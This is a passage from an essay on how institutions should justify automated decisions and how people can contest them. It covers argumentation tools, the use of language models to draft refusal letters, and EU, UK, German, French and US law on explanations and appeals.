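Some philosophers doubt that individuals should have even a right to an explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. According to Huang and Grote, she proposes, among other things, assessing the models' effects on society instead. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is usually superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its defenders want. They extend this argument to explanations of whole systems. They accept that an explanation is occasionally the only way to expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right.

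Taylor's objection mostly does not apply to justifications, because an institution does not have to extract them from its model. The authority can take the rule from the benefits act and the facts from Nadia's file. The objection applies only if the model's score is the main evidence.

Karlan and Kugelberg also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies. This objection is weak when the decision-maker is a public authority, since many countries already require officials to give reasons when they refuse a benefit. It is stronger in hiring, where an employer often owes a rejected applicant no reasons. If the law required reasons only when software had sorted the applications, an employer could avoid the duty by having a manager skim them instead. It would be better to base the duty on what the person stands to lose than on whether software was involved.

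The objection is strongest against licensing. A government can introduce a crude eligibility rule that affects a million people without getting a licence. Malgieri and Pasquale could reply that software repeats the same mistake in every case, but so does a badly drafted regulation. A better reply is that a government must publish its regulations, whereas a model's target and threshold are often secret. That reply supports design publicity more than licensing.

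A right to justification also costs money. Suppose an official who earns 40 euros an hour needs half an hour to write a justification. That 20 euros is less than 5% of one month of Nadia's supplement, but it would be absurd to spend as much on every comment that a social media platform deletes. Institutions could reduce the cost by giving short reasons at first and full ones on request. The cost per decision of justifying a whole system depends on how many decisions the institution uses it to make. If a justification statement cost 200,000 euros, it would add 4 euros to each of 50,000 decisions but 400 euros to each of 500. This is a good argument for requiring less of small firms unless their systems are especially dangerous.

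### When people disagree about the norm

Publishing a norm does not make everyone accept it. Suppose the authority wants its model to be equally fair to claimants born in the country and those born abroad. In both groups, the model wrongly stops payments to 10% of the people who live without a partner and misses 20% of those who live with one.

| Group of 1,000 claimants | Have a partner | Rightly stopped | Wrongly stopped | Share of stopped payments that are mistakes |
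|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 500 | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| Born abroad | 200 | 160 | 80 | 33% |

The authority can truthfully say that its error rates are equal for both groups. A claimant born abroad can reply that a third of the decisions to stop payments in her group are mistakes, three times the share in the other group. Unless the model becomes much more accurate, the authority can equalise these shares only by making the error rates unequal.

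Huang and Grote cite Reuben Binns's view that public institutions should justify their rules by common principles rather than controversial claims that citizens might reasonably reject. This excludes justifications that depend on religious doctrine, for example, but people can defend both definitions of fairness by appeal to equal treatment. Somebody therefore has to choose between them, and in a democracy that should be the legislature or a body that answers to it. A reviewer who prefers the other definition should still apply the one the responsible body lawfully chose and published, though Nadia can campaign to change it. But if the definition was just a software default that nobody chose, the reviewer has no decision to respect and should ask the authority to defend the definition.

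### When a private firm claims discretion

Gillis and Simons argue that private companies that deliver important services owe a justification for their decisions, even if they claim the freedom to choose their own customers and employees. In their view, Facebook must justify its content moderation to the public or the public's representatives. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) bases a right to an explanation from businesses on trust. Loi and colleagues accept profit as a legitimate goal in a market economy, within moral and legal limits.

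If profit is a legitimate goal, a bank can justify a strict threshold by saying that it prefers to take little risk. An applicant can't demand a loan just because another bank would have approved her. But the bank must still use accurate facts about her, and it can't set a higher threshold for Indian applicants, as in Shyam's case.

The case for discretion also weakens when a refused person has nowhere else to apply. If every bank in a region uses the same vendor's model and the same threshold, the vendor's choice affects applicants much as a law would. A bank can then no longer justify its discretion by saying that applicants are free to try another bank.

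## Methods for producing and contesting justifications

An institution that accepts a duty to justify its refusals must still write the justifications and deal with the replies. EU law gives it little practical help with either. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, provide for explanations but contain no guidelines for turning their provisions into system requirements. Researchers have proposed several procedures. Most treat an appeal as an exchange of arguments but differ in how they decide which argument wins.

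### Algocate

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer published an early procedure in 2021, with a prototype called Algocate. A person contests a decision by referring to norms, and the tool generates evidence for and against the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but the framework is hard to use in practice, because it needs a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength.

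An invented lender shows what a tool of this kind would need them for. Suppose its whole policy consists of three rules:

1. Refuse if monthly debt payments exceed 45% of income.
2. Approve if the new loan replaces old ones and lowers the monthly payments.
3. Refuse if the applicant has defaulted in the past two years.

The policy also says that rule 3 outranks rule 2 and rule 2 outranks rule 1.

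Marc, an invented applicant, earns €2,000 a month and pays €960 a month on two loans. His ratio is 48%, so the lender refuses him under rule 1. But he wants the new loan to replace both old ones, which would reduce his payments to €840. He states his challenge as a claim with a reason: the lender should approve the loan because it would lower his monthly payments.

The software finds that rule 2 matches this reason and takes the two amounts from Marc's application as evidence for approval. It lists rule 1 and the ratio of 48% as evidence against approval. Rule 2 outranks rule 1, so the argument for approval currently prevails. The software then searches the remaining rules and finds a default from 14 months ago in Marc's record, which triggers rule 3, and rule 3 outranks rule 2.

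Marc replies that the default was by his father, who has the same name. No rule can settle whose default it was, so an employee has to look at the loan agreement and decide. If Marc is right, the employee corrects the record and approves the loan.

### Writing the norms down

Freiesleben and colleagues' objection is least serious for decisions like Marc's, because a lender that applies a written rule by computer has already specified most of what the tool needs. The law often supplies the ranking too, since a statute outranks an office manual and an exception outranks the rule it qualifies.

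Software can also work with incomplete rules if it reports the gaps. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a program that first looks for rules that apply to a situation. If it finds none, it reports that the situation is outside the regulations it covers. If some rules apply but the known facts satisfy none of them, it reports the case as undecided and prompts the user for missing information. Otherwise it combines the rules that the facts satisfy. For example, "must" and "may" together produce an obligation, and "must not" and "need not" produce a prohibition. If the rules cannot be combined, the program reports a contradiction.

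That procedure does not rank the rules in its final step. Marc's case would therefore produce a contradiction, because one rule forbids the loan and another calls for it. To avoid this, the lender would have to write the exception into rule 1. It could also have an employee resolve the conflict, which is slower but better than an automatic refusal.

The objection is much more serious for discretionary decisions. Suppose a benefits act allows extra payments in cases of "exceptional hardship". Nobody can list every kind of hardship in advance, and a tool that recognises only listed hardships would reject people the provision was meant to help. Ranking the arguments is harder still. A university may have to compare an applicant who has slightly better grades with one who looked after a sick parent during her exams. If the software always put grades first, it would replace the university's discretion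 with a rule that nobody had adopted.

Even a strict rule may contain a word that requires judgment, such as "partner" in the cohabitation rule.

The method can be useful even when a lender can write down all its norms, because the lender may still need a learned model to apply them. For example, it can state that it wants borrowers who will repay but need a model to predict who they are. But then its main argument against an applicant is a prediction, and Algocate's kind of evidence can connect the prediction to the norm without showing that the prediction is right.

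For discretionary decisions, a more modest version would still be useful. The software could list the considerations each side has raised, and an official would weigh them and have to respond to each one.

### An appeal as a dialogue

In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure that treats both the model and the organisation using it as a black box. An appeal can challenge the input data, the algorithm or the decision. The decision subject and a representative of the institution then take turns presenting arguments, and the institution does not have to set out all its reasons at the start.

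The proposal lists seven kinds of argument that a decision subject might use, and lets each institution's policies and legal norms determine which are admissible. She can say that the decision is unfair, that it violates a norm, or that it relies on a false fact. She can also say that the institution chose the wrong norm or applied it badly, or that it put something in the wrong category, for example by counting her adult children as dependants. She can also point to a similar person who received a different decision, or give a counterexample to a general claim.

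The procedure also distinguishes arguments by what supports them. A supposition is a conclusion stated without support, an association argument derives its conclusion from other claims, and a perception argument relies on the inputs that the system used, such as an identity card. Suppositions are always the weakest and perception arguments are normally the strongest, while the context determines the rest of the order.

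The sample lines about a youth loan combine into a short appeal. The lender supposes that it should reject the application. The applicant supposes the opposite, which amounts to asking why. The lender answers that she is over 18. She replies that she is under 25 and unemployed, an argument that is stronger if the loan's conditions explicitly make an exception for such people. The lender then disputes that she is under 25, because her identity card shows she is 26. Unless she can show that the card is wrong or that the system misread it, she has no stronger argument and her appeal fails. She would have won if the lender had run out of arguments first.

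This procedure partly answers Freiesleben and colleagues. The lender had to state only the reasons the applicant disputed, and the two sides may also argue about which argument is stronger. But if software decides the winner, the institution needs a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence. Dignum and colleagues accept that people should be able to contest the list itself. Otherwise an institution could win many appeals by leaving arguments about fairness off the list.

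A more serious problem with letting the last speaker win is that a weak argument can win because it goes unanswered. Suppose the authority tells Nadia that her electricity use points to a second adult, and she cannot think of a reply. She loses under the dialogue's rules, even though the authority has the burden of proof and its argument may be too weak to meet it. The reviewer should therefore check at the end whether the undefeated arguments prove what the authority has to prove.

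Ranking perception arguments highest creates a similar risk. The identity card establishes the applicant's age, which is what the rule is about. Nadia's meter reading may be equally accurate, but it establishes only how much electricity she used. Inferring from it that she lives with a partner is an association argument, and the authority should not treat that inference as being as strong as the reading itself.

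### Giving arguments numbers

Another approach uses computational argumentation, which represents claims and the conflicts between them formally, to calculate which claims win. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue that a contestable system has to explain itself interactively and revise its decisions after a successful challenge. They think computational argumentation is ideally suited to this. In quantitative versions, each argument starts with a strength between 0 and 1, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower.

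In one well-known formula, DF-QuAD, several supporting arguments with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on have the combined strength

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

and the same formula gives the combined strength A of several attacks. If a claim with starting strength b has only supporters, its new strength is b + (1 − b)S. If it has only attackers, its new strength is b − bA.

Suppose the claim that Nadia lives with a partner starts at 0.5. The argument from her electricity use has a strength of 0.6, and the one from the second name on her parcels has 0.5. Their combined strength is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which raises the claim to 0.9.

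Nadia then produces the hospital's letter about her dialysis machine. The letter attacks the electricity argument with a strength of 0.8 and reduces it from 0.6 to 0.12. Proof that her brother owns the parcels attacks the other argument with a strength of 0.9 and reduces it from 0.5 to 0.05. The two arguments then have a combined strength of 0.164, so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.164, or about 0.58.

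Nadia has answered both arguments almost completely, but the claim's score is still above one half, at 0.58. If the score had started at 0.3, it would have ended at about 0.41. Whether the claim stays above one half therefore depends on its starting score, and the formula includes no method for choosing that score. The 0.58 is also not a probability, so the authority could not use it to show that cohabitation is more likely than not.

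The calculation does let everyone see which numbers produced the result. Nadia could dispute the 0.5 and have the authority recalculate, which is much easier than disputing a weight inside a neural network. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) cites applications to fraud in online shopping, fake news and claim verification. In those fields, people can compare the results with known answers and adjust the numbers. The authority would need something similar, such as past cases in which inspectors had established who lived in the household.

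### Writing for the person refused

The argument calculated to be the winner may still not answer a refused person's question. The application of Tajouri and colleagues' framework to French university admissions suggests a simple check, in which the institution collects applicants' actual objections and identifies which of its reasons responds to each one. For example, the defence that Parcoursup is lawful does not tell a good student why she did not get a place. A university could tell her how many places it had, which criteria it applied and how she compared with the last person admitted. She might still be disappointed, but she could check that information.

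Kolářová and Schmude propose four principles for justifications addressed to decision subjects. A justification should be normative, describing the norms, values and intentions behind a system rather than its mechanics. It should be argumentative, presenting the views of the different parties involved. It should be challengeable, so that readers feel invited to disagree. It should also be relational, suiting the relationship between the institution and the reader.

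In their view, both of their sample sheets for the Austrian jobseeker system follow all four principles. They also suggest flowcharts showing who is involved in a decision and accounts of how designers chose the training data.

The argumentative principle is poorly suited to appeals unless the institution also takes a side. If the authority's letter only listed reasons for and against stopping Nadia's supplement, she would not know which of them she had to refute. The authority should also state which reasons it relied on and why it preferred them to the others. The opposing reasons would then help her, because they might include an exception she had not heard of.

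Kolářová and Schmude do not want justifications to make individuals responsible for policing institutions. They compare this to cookie banners, which ask people to protect their own privacy and lead many to give up. If an organisation claims that its algorithm ignores race and a decision looks racially biased, the person affected should have an easy way to start a review.

People can also help choose the norms before any decisions are made. Kolářová and Schmude describe a system for distributing donated food that Lee and colleagues designed with members of a local community in 2019. The participants chose how to prioritise values such as income, access to food and travel time. They then became more willing to accept decisions, even those that sent a donation elsewhere.

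### What people want to challenge

A challenge to an automated decision can target more than the result. The University of Melbourne's *Challenging decisions made by algorithm* asks whether people should be able to contest the data, a decision by an algorithm that worked as programmed, or the use of an algorithm at all. In research that Kolářová and Schmude cite, Langer and colleagues identified fairness, morality and informed consent as central concerns of people affected by automated decisions. An account of the model's weights does not by itself address any of these concerns.

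In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Yurrita Semperena (2025) studied the information and procedures people need to contest automated decisions. She interviewed people about a system that detects illegal holiday rentals. Her main finding was that contesting a decision is cooperative work. People make sense of the decision with others, rely on social support, and see responsibility as shared among several parties. Their ability to challenge the decision depends on their dealings with front-line officials and third parties.

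This is a problem for procedures designed for one person to exchange arguments with one institution. Nadia might need a nurse to explain how much electricity her dialysis machine uses, her brother to find his tenancy agreement, and an adviser to tell her that the authority has the burden of proof. A dialogue tool should give her time to find these people and let them all contribute.

Yurrita Semperena also ran an online experiment about loan decisions. Explanations and the possibility of appeal both made people rate the process as fairer, but she found no evidence that human oversight did. In a later study, human intervention did have a positive effect. The decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the origin of the data also affected people's judgments. These studies measured only perceptions, but they give institutions a reason to tell people what an official will do in an appeal,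 since just saying that a human oversees the system may not reassure them.

### Who should write the justification

*Designing for Contestation* (2021) explains that under Australian administrative law, a person with standing to appeal can request a statement of reasons. The statement should contain findings on the important questions of fact, the evidence for those findings, and the reasons for the decision. The paper predicted that an algorithmic system, or an official using one, would have difficulty supplying this information. A language model can now write all three parts within seconds, but its findings may be false.

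Muralidharan and Savulescu would have a second AI produce the justification by arguing for the first one's output. Babic and colleagues, who include Savulescu, are more cautious and leave open whether institutions should ever automate justifications. Kolářová and Schmude distinguish the justifications they want from generated ones that merely rationalise a model's individual outputs.

The main argument for automating justifications is that it saves money. If an official takes half an hour to write each one, at a cost of €20, an authority that refuses 50,000 people a year would spend €1 million a year on justifications. If a model writes the drafts and an official checks each one in ten minutes, the cost falls to about €333,000, plus the cost of the software. Without this saving, the authority might send everyone a standard letter.

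But the authority would also lose a check on its decisions if officials stopped writing the justifications. An official who has to justify the conclusion that Nadia probably lives with a partner may notice that they can't, and decide not to stop the payment. A model told to defend the decision will produce a defence anyway. The authority could reduce this risk by instructing the model to list the evidence on both sides and report when it does not satisfy the rule. It could also require a good justification before stopping a payment, and send any case without one to an official first.

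Officials who write justifications themselves also copy standard paragraphs, leave out awkward facts and defend their colleagues. A model could help by comparing an official's draft with the file and flagging documents that the draft ignores. An official who decides the facts before reading a model's draft is less likely to adopt the model's view of them, so the safest division of work is probably for the official to record the rule and the facts she relies on, for the model to turn them into a clear letter, and for the official to check it. This would save less money than full automation, since the official would still have to read the file.

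The institution should have to answer for a justification, whoever writes it. Dignum and colleagues note that the GDPR does not specify whether the system or the organisation should supply the justification, but that the responsible organisation has to justify the decision either way. If a refusal letter cites a rule that does not exist, the authority cannot blame the software and treat the refusal as justified.

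### What a language model adds, and what to check

Algocate and the dialogue procedures need arguments in a form that software can process, but people write letters. Language models could convert the letters into that form. If Nadia writes that her dialysis machine runs every night, a model could classify this as an attack on the argument from her electricity use and enter it in the procedure. It could also translate her letter, find an exception in the benefits act, or draft her side of the appeal. The software should show her its version of each argument in plain words before anyone relies on it, because a misreading could record a concession she never meant to make.

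The authority's own letter needs closer checking. Suppose a model drafts the sentence "Delivery records show that an unrelated adult has lived with you since March." The records show only that parcels with a second name on them have arrived since March. They do not show that this person lives there, is unrelated to Nadia, or moved in when the first parcel came. An official who checks only that the delivery records exist would miss all three unsupported claims.

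She should instead compare each claim with the document meant to support it. She should confirm that the cited rule is in force and says what the letter claims, and search the file for evidence that the letter omits. She also has to check that the letter gives the authority's actual grounds, since a model may supply a better reason that nobody at the authority had considered.

An official can sign a decision without having done any of this. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, an article by the French data protection authority (CNIL), divides checking a system's output into understanding it and evaluating it. For a score, the official first needs to know the scale and the critical thresholds, and then has to judge whether the score is relevant to the case. The article also mentions evaluators who proposed alternatives to a system's output and did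 no better than the system. An authority that relies on human checks should therefore plant errors in the outputs and measure how many its officials find.

Rerunning the same software is no substitute for such a check. *Designing for Contestation* raises the question of whether an algorithmic review would produce the same decision. It usually would if the model, record and threshold were unchanged.

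### Trials on real cases

The proposals have had very different amounts of contact with real decisions.

| Proposal | What people have used it on |
|---|---|
| Algocate | A working prototype. Henin also lists France's system for allocating donated hearts as an application of his research. |
| Dignum and colleagues' dialogue | Invented lines about loans. |
| Quantitative argumentation | Tasks such as fraud detection and claim verification. |
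| Tajouri and colleagues' framework | French university admissions, as an analysis of the reasons given. |
| Kolářová and Schmude's principles | Two sample sheets about an Austrian system that never went into use. |
| A second AI that writes justifications | Thought experiments about patients and loan applicants. |

The heart allocation system is the most promising of these for a proper test, because its rules are formal and its decisions have serious consequences. Henin was still working on the subject in 2023, when he gave a talk on explaining, justifying and contesting organ allocation, according to a bulletin of the Société informatique de France (2023), the French computing society. But studying an allocation system falls far short of having doctors or patients use a tool to appeal against its decisions.

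Researchers could run a useful trial with old appeals in which later evidence had settled the facts. One group of reviewers would get the file with an ordinary refusal letter, a second would get the arguments in structured form, and a third would get a letter drafted by a language model. Researchers could then count how many wrong refusals and how many correct ones each group reversed. They should also have decision subjects prepare some of the appeals themselves, because a procedure that works well for trained reviewers may be useless to someone unfamiliar with benefits law.

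## What the law lets a challenger demand

A refused person cannot require an institution to use any of these methods. Her rights depend on where she lives, whether a company or a public authority refused her, and whether a human took a real part in the decision. Some laws entitle her to an explanation, and some to reasons that come close to a justification. Others let her contest the decision without specifying what that involves.

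### The right to contest in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or affect her to a similar degree. An institution may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives her at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision.

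The GDPR does not define "contest", so a person can't tell from the text what she has to show, what the human reviewer has to examine, or when the institution must change its decision. The reviewer also works for that institution and might only rerun the software. A court might well demand more, but it would have to set the standard itself.

Article 12 helps a little. An institution that does not act on a request under Article 22 must tell the person why within a month, and tell her that she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. But the article does not specify whether the reasons must show that the refusal was right. The institution might also argue that it acted on her request by having somebody look at the case again.

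### When a score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, and each side can then claim that the other is responsible. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) dealt with this in *SCHUFA*. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for information about her score after a lender refused her a loan. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it either, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates it.

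The Court held that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when a consumer's score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that it was not obvious that a score is a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks do.

A score that carries less weight may therefore fall outside Article 22. *Two Means to an End Goal* describes a model that the French family benefits office uses to predict fraud. It covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. If investigators then decide each case from what they find, a household may have no right under Article 22 to contest the flag. The household could argue that an intrusive investigation affects it significantly, whatever the result.

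*SCHUFA* also leaves a loan applicant with a practical problem. If the score is the decision, she can contest it with the agency, which can correct the score but cannot give her a loan. Article 22 may not oblige the bank to reconsider its refusal if an employee there took a real part in it.

The judgment is more helpful to Nadia. A benefits authority would normally rely on a law, and Article 22(3) does not directly apply to decisions that a law authorises. But the Court held that such a law must give people at least the same three rights: to obtain human intervention, to have their views heard and to challenge the decision.

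### The right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) established how much information this requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

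A court-appointed expert in the Vienna case thought CK should get the data behind each factor, the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to get a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", which largely settles the dispute that began in 2016. The institution must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

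This is a right to a faithful explanation, not to a justification. If Dun & Bradstreet had marked CK down because of her address, it could satisfy Article 15(1)(h) by saying so clearly, without defending the use of addresses. The Court still described contesting decisions as the main purpose of the right. Counterfactual explanations serve that purpose poorly if, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue, they reveal only that the model is wrong about somebody similar. The Court lets national judges decide whether such an explanation is sufficient, so they can ask for more.

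A challenger may find the opening words of Article 15(1) more useful, since they entitle her to see the data about her. The Court pointed out that this right lets her check whether the data are correct. Aisha, whose bank may have an outdated debt-to-income ratio for her, could ask for her record without waiting for the bank to choose a helpful counterfactual. Article 16 then entitles her to have mistakes corrected.

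Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence for overturning a decision and argue that people already have some legal rights to them. Their argument is strongest for wrong inputs and reasonable for evidence that the model ignored, since a person may express her point of view and have incomplete data completed. It is much weaker for predictive multiplicity, because neither Article 15 nor the two judgments require an institution to train 20 models and count how many would have refused her.

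### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could not tell CK more without revealing a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data in that situation. The CJEU rejected any such general rule. If an institution believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

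Judges could therefore examine the expert's list of other people's scores even if CK never saw it. They could check for a double standard like the one at Sam's bank, which required a lower credit score from white applicants than from him. But the challenger may have to trust a judge's comparison of records she cannot read, and the judge may not know which differences between applicants matter.

Enforcing the right can also take years. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information. In February 2025, the CJEU answered the questions about enforcing that ruling, and the Vienna court still had to apply the answer.

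### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to permit automated decisions under certain conditions instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. The proposal would also have let an institution treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) criticised the move away from a prohibition. The proposal would have made automated decisions easier to defend but kept the right to contest them.

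According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise text from the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate, appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

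A less prominent change, to the right of access, could matter more to challengers. The Commission wanted to treat requests as abuse if people made them for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might then have refused to show an applicant her file because she wanted evidence for a complaint about her loan. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) would instead require the institution to show that the person intends abuse, for example by hoping for a refusal so that she can demand compensation. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes a similar test in the October position. A person who wants to find out whether a decision about her was right should pass such a test easily.

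### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring, exam supervision and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

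Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act applies even if a human makes the decision with a system's help. April, the job applicant whom the hiring software ranked outside the top three, would probably have no right to contest Herbert's choice under Article 22, because Herbert made it. She could use Article 86 to find out what part the ranking played in his decision.

The system's role is a matter of explanation, but "main elements" is ambiguous. If the authority stopped Nadia's supplement, she could argue that the main elements of the decision are the cohabitation rule and the evidence that she has a partner. The authority could answer that they are the score, the threshold and the result. Nadia's reading makes the right more useful and has some support in the preamble, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Even on her reading,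 Article 86 does not entitle her to a human review or a reversal.

It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU then amended the act. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the amendments had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to systems used for loans, jobs and benefits. According to Digital Policy Alert, the provisional agreement behind the amendments also set new dates for Article 26(11), which requires institutions to tell people when a high-risk system is being used.

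Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so a challenger could argue that it has applied since August. An institution could reply that the rules defining high-risk systems are in the postponed chapter, so no system meets the definition yet. A challenger would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before 2 December 2027.

### Do institutions already owe a justification?

Moerel and Storm, and later Malgieri, think that the GDPR already requires more than explanations. Their argument starts from Article 5, which requires institutions to process personal data lawfully and fairly and to use accurate and relevant data. Article 5(2) also requires them to be able to demonstrate compliance. Making an automated decision is a way of processing personal data, so an institution must be able to demonstrate that it decided lawfully and fairly, using accurate and relevant data. Moerel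 and Storm apply this to the correlations a system relies on, and Malgieri applies it to each of the data protection principles.

Article 21 of the GDPR allows a person to object, for reasons connected with her situation, when an authority processes her data for a public task. The authority must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, so it has a duty to justify the processing to her as an individual. Article 21 does not cover loans where the bank processes the data because a contract requires it.

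The CJEU has also let individuals benefit from the duty to demonstrate compliance. After hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court held in 2023 that the agency must prove its security was appropriate if a victim sues for compensation. A person suing over an automated decision could try to argue that the institution must likewise prove its statistics were appropriate.

One good objection is that Article 5(2) does not require institutions to demonstrate anything to the decision subject. Articles 13 to 15 list the information she can demand, and a justification is not on the list. An institution could withhold its proof until a regulator or a court asked for it.

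The second objection is that the institution has to show that it handled personal data properly, which is different from showing that it reached the right decision. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The CJEU held that the analysis was not itself personal data, and that giving them access to it would serve to open up administrative documents rather than to protect privacy. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that a candidate's exam answers are his personal data, but that he cannot use data protection law to correct wrong answers after the exam.

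In 2019, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt concluded from such cases that data protection law, as the Court interprets it, is not meant to ensure accurate decisions. They proposed a new "right to reasonable inferences", which would require institutions to justify certain high-risk inferences about people. Such a right would add little if Article 5 already required those justifications.

The accountability argument is convincing for the system and the data, but weak for the individual outcome. Nadia would have to rely on benefits law and administrative procedure law to make the authority show that she lives with a partner.

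### The duty of public authorities to give reasons

A public authority needs a legal basis for stopping a payment, whereas a bank generally needs none for declining to lend. The reasons the authority gives must therefore include the premises of a justification, which are a rule and the facts that make it apply to the person.

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, to hear a person before taking a measure that would adversely affect her, and to let her see her file. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the CJEU explained that the reasons must show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the person to understand the decision and for a court to review it, but need not cover every relevant fact. The Court also separated whether an institution gave reasons from whether those reasons are correct, so an institution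 can meet the duty to give reasons and still lose because its reasons are wrong.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening airline passengers, the CJEU warned that people may lose their right to an effective remedy if a program is too opaque for anyone to understand why it singled them out. It required that courts be able to examine the grounds and evidence for a decision against a passenger, including the screening criteria and how the program works.

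National law governs most benefits. In Germany, section 35 of the tenth book of the Social Code would require the authority to tell Nadia the essential facts and legal grounds that led it to its decision. This duty combines justification with explanation, because the authority has to give grounds in fact and law, and those grounds have to be the ones it acted on. An argument that a second model composed afterwards might satisfy the first requirement but not the second.

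German law lets an authority that uses automatic equipment leave out the reasons for a decision if the circumstances do not call for them, but the person can then demand them within a year. Stopping a single parent's supplement surely does call for reasons. Under section 31a of the same book, the authority must also consider any facts that matter to the individual case and that the automated procedure would have missed, which for Nadia would include the dialysis machine.

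She could then file an objection, and the office deciding it would have to check whether the decision was lawful and expedient. If she lost, she could go to a social court, which investigates the facts itself. German law gives the reviewer a standard and the power to reverse the decision, and both apply whether or not software was involved.

French law explicitly requires both justification and explanation. Authorities must state the legal and factual considerations behind many unfavourable decisions. If an authority used an algorithm to help it decide, the person affected can also ask how much the algorithm contributed, which data it processed, and which parameters and weights it applied to their case. Nadia would get the cohabitation rule and the evidence under the first duty, and something like the list of contributions she has already received under the second.

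### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now generally take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. A modified form of the old restrictions still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

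In return, organisations must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The act does not specify whether "information about" the decision means an explanation, a justification or just a notice that it was automated. It defines contesting no more clearly than EU law does. The government can add detail through regulations.

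The right to meaningful information about the logic involved also survives. UK courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* into account but do not have to follow them, because the CJEU decided both cases after the UK left the EU.

The requirement that human involvement be meaningful should at least prevent an employer from avoiding the safeguards by having a manager approve every recommendation without reading it. But if the manager spends five minutes on each file, the rules may not apply to a rejected applicant at all, even if the manager nearly always follows the software.

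As in Germany, someone who has lost a benefit has a better route than someone refused by a private company. After asking the department to reconsider, she can usually appeal to an independent tribunal, which can make its own findings of fact and replace the decision. Someone refused by a company usually has no such tribunal and has to start with the company itself.

### Lenders in the United States

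American credit law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the required score.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, these reasons are explanations. They must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or argue that it should have. In the commentary's example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

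Federal law also does not require the lender to reconsider. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant see the report and dispute errors in it. The credit agency must usually investigate within 30 days and correct or delete anything it cannot verify. The lender may still decline to reopen her application, so she may have to apply again.

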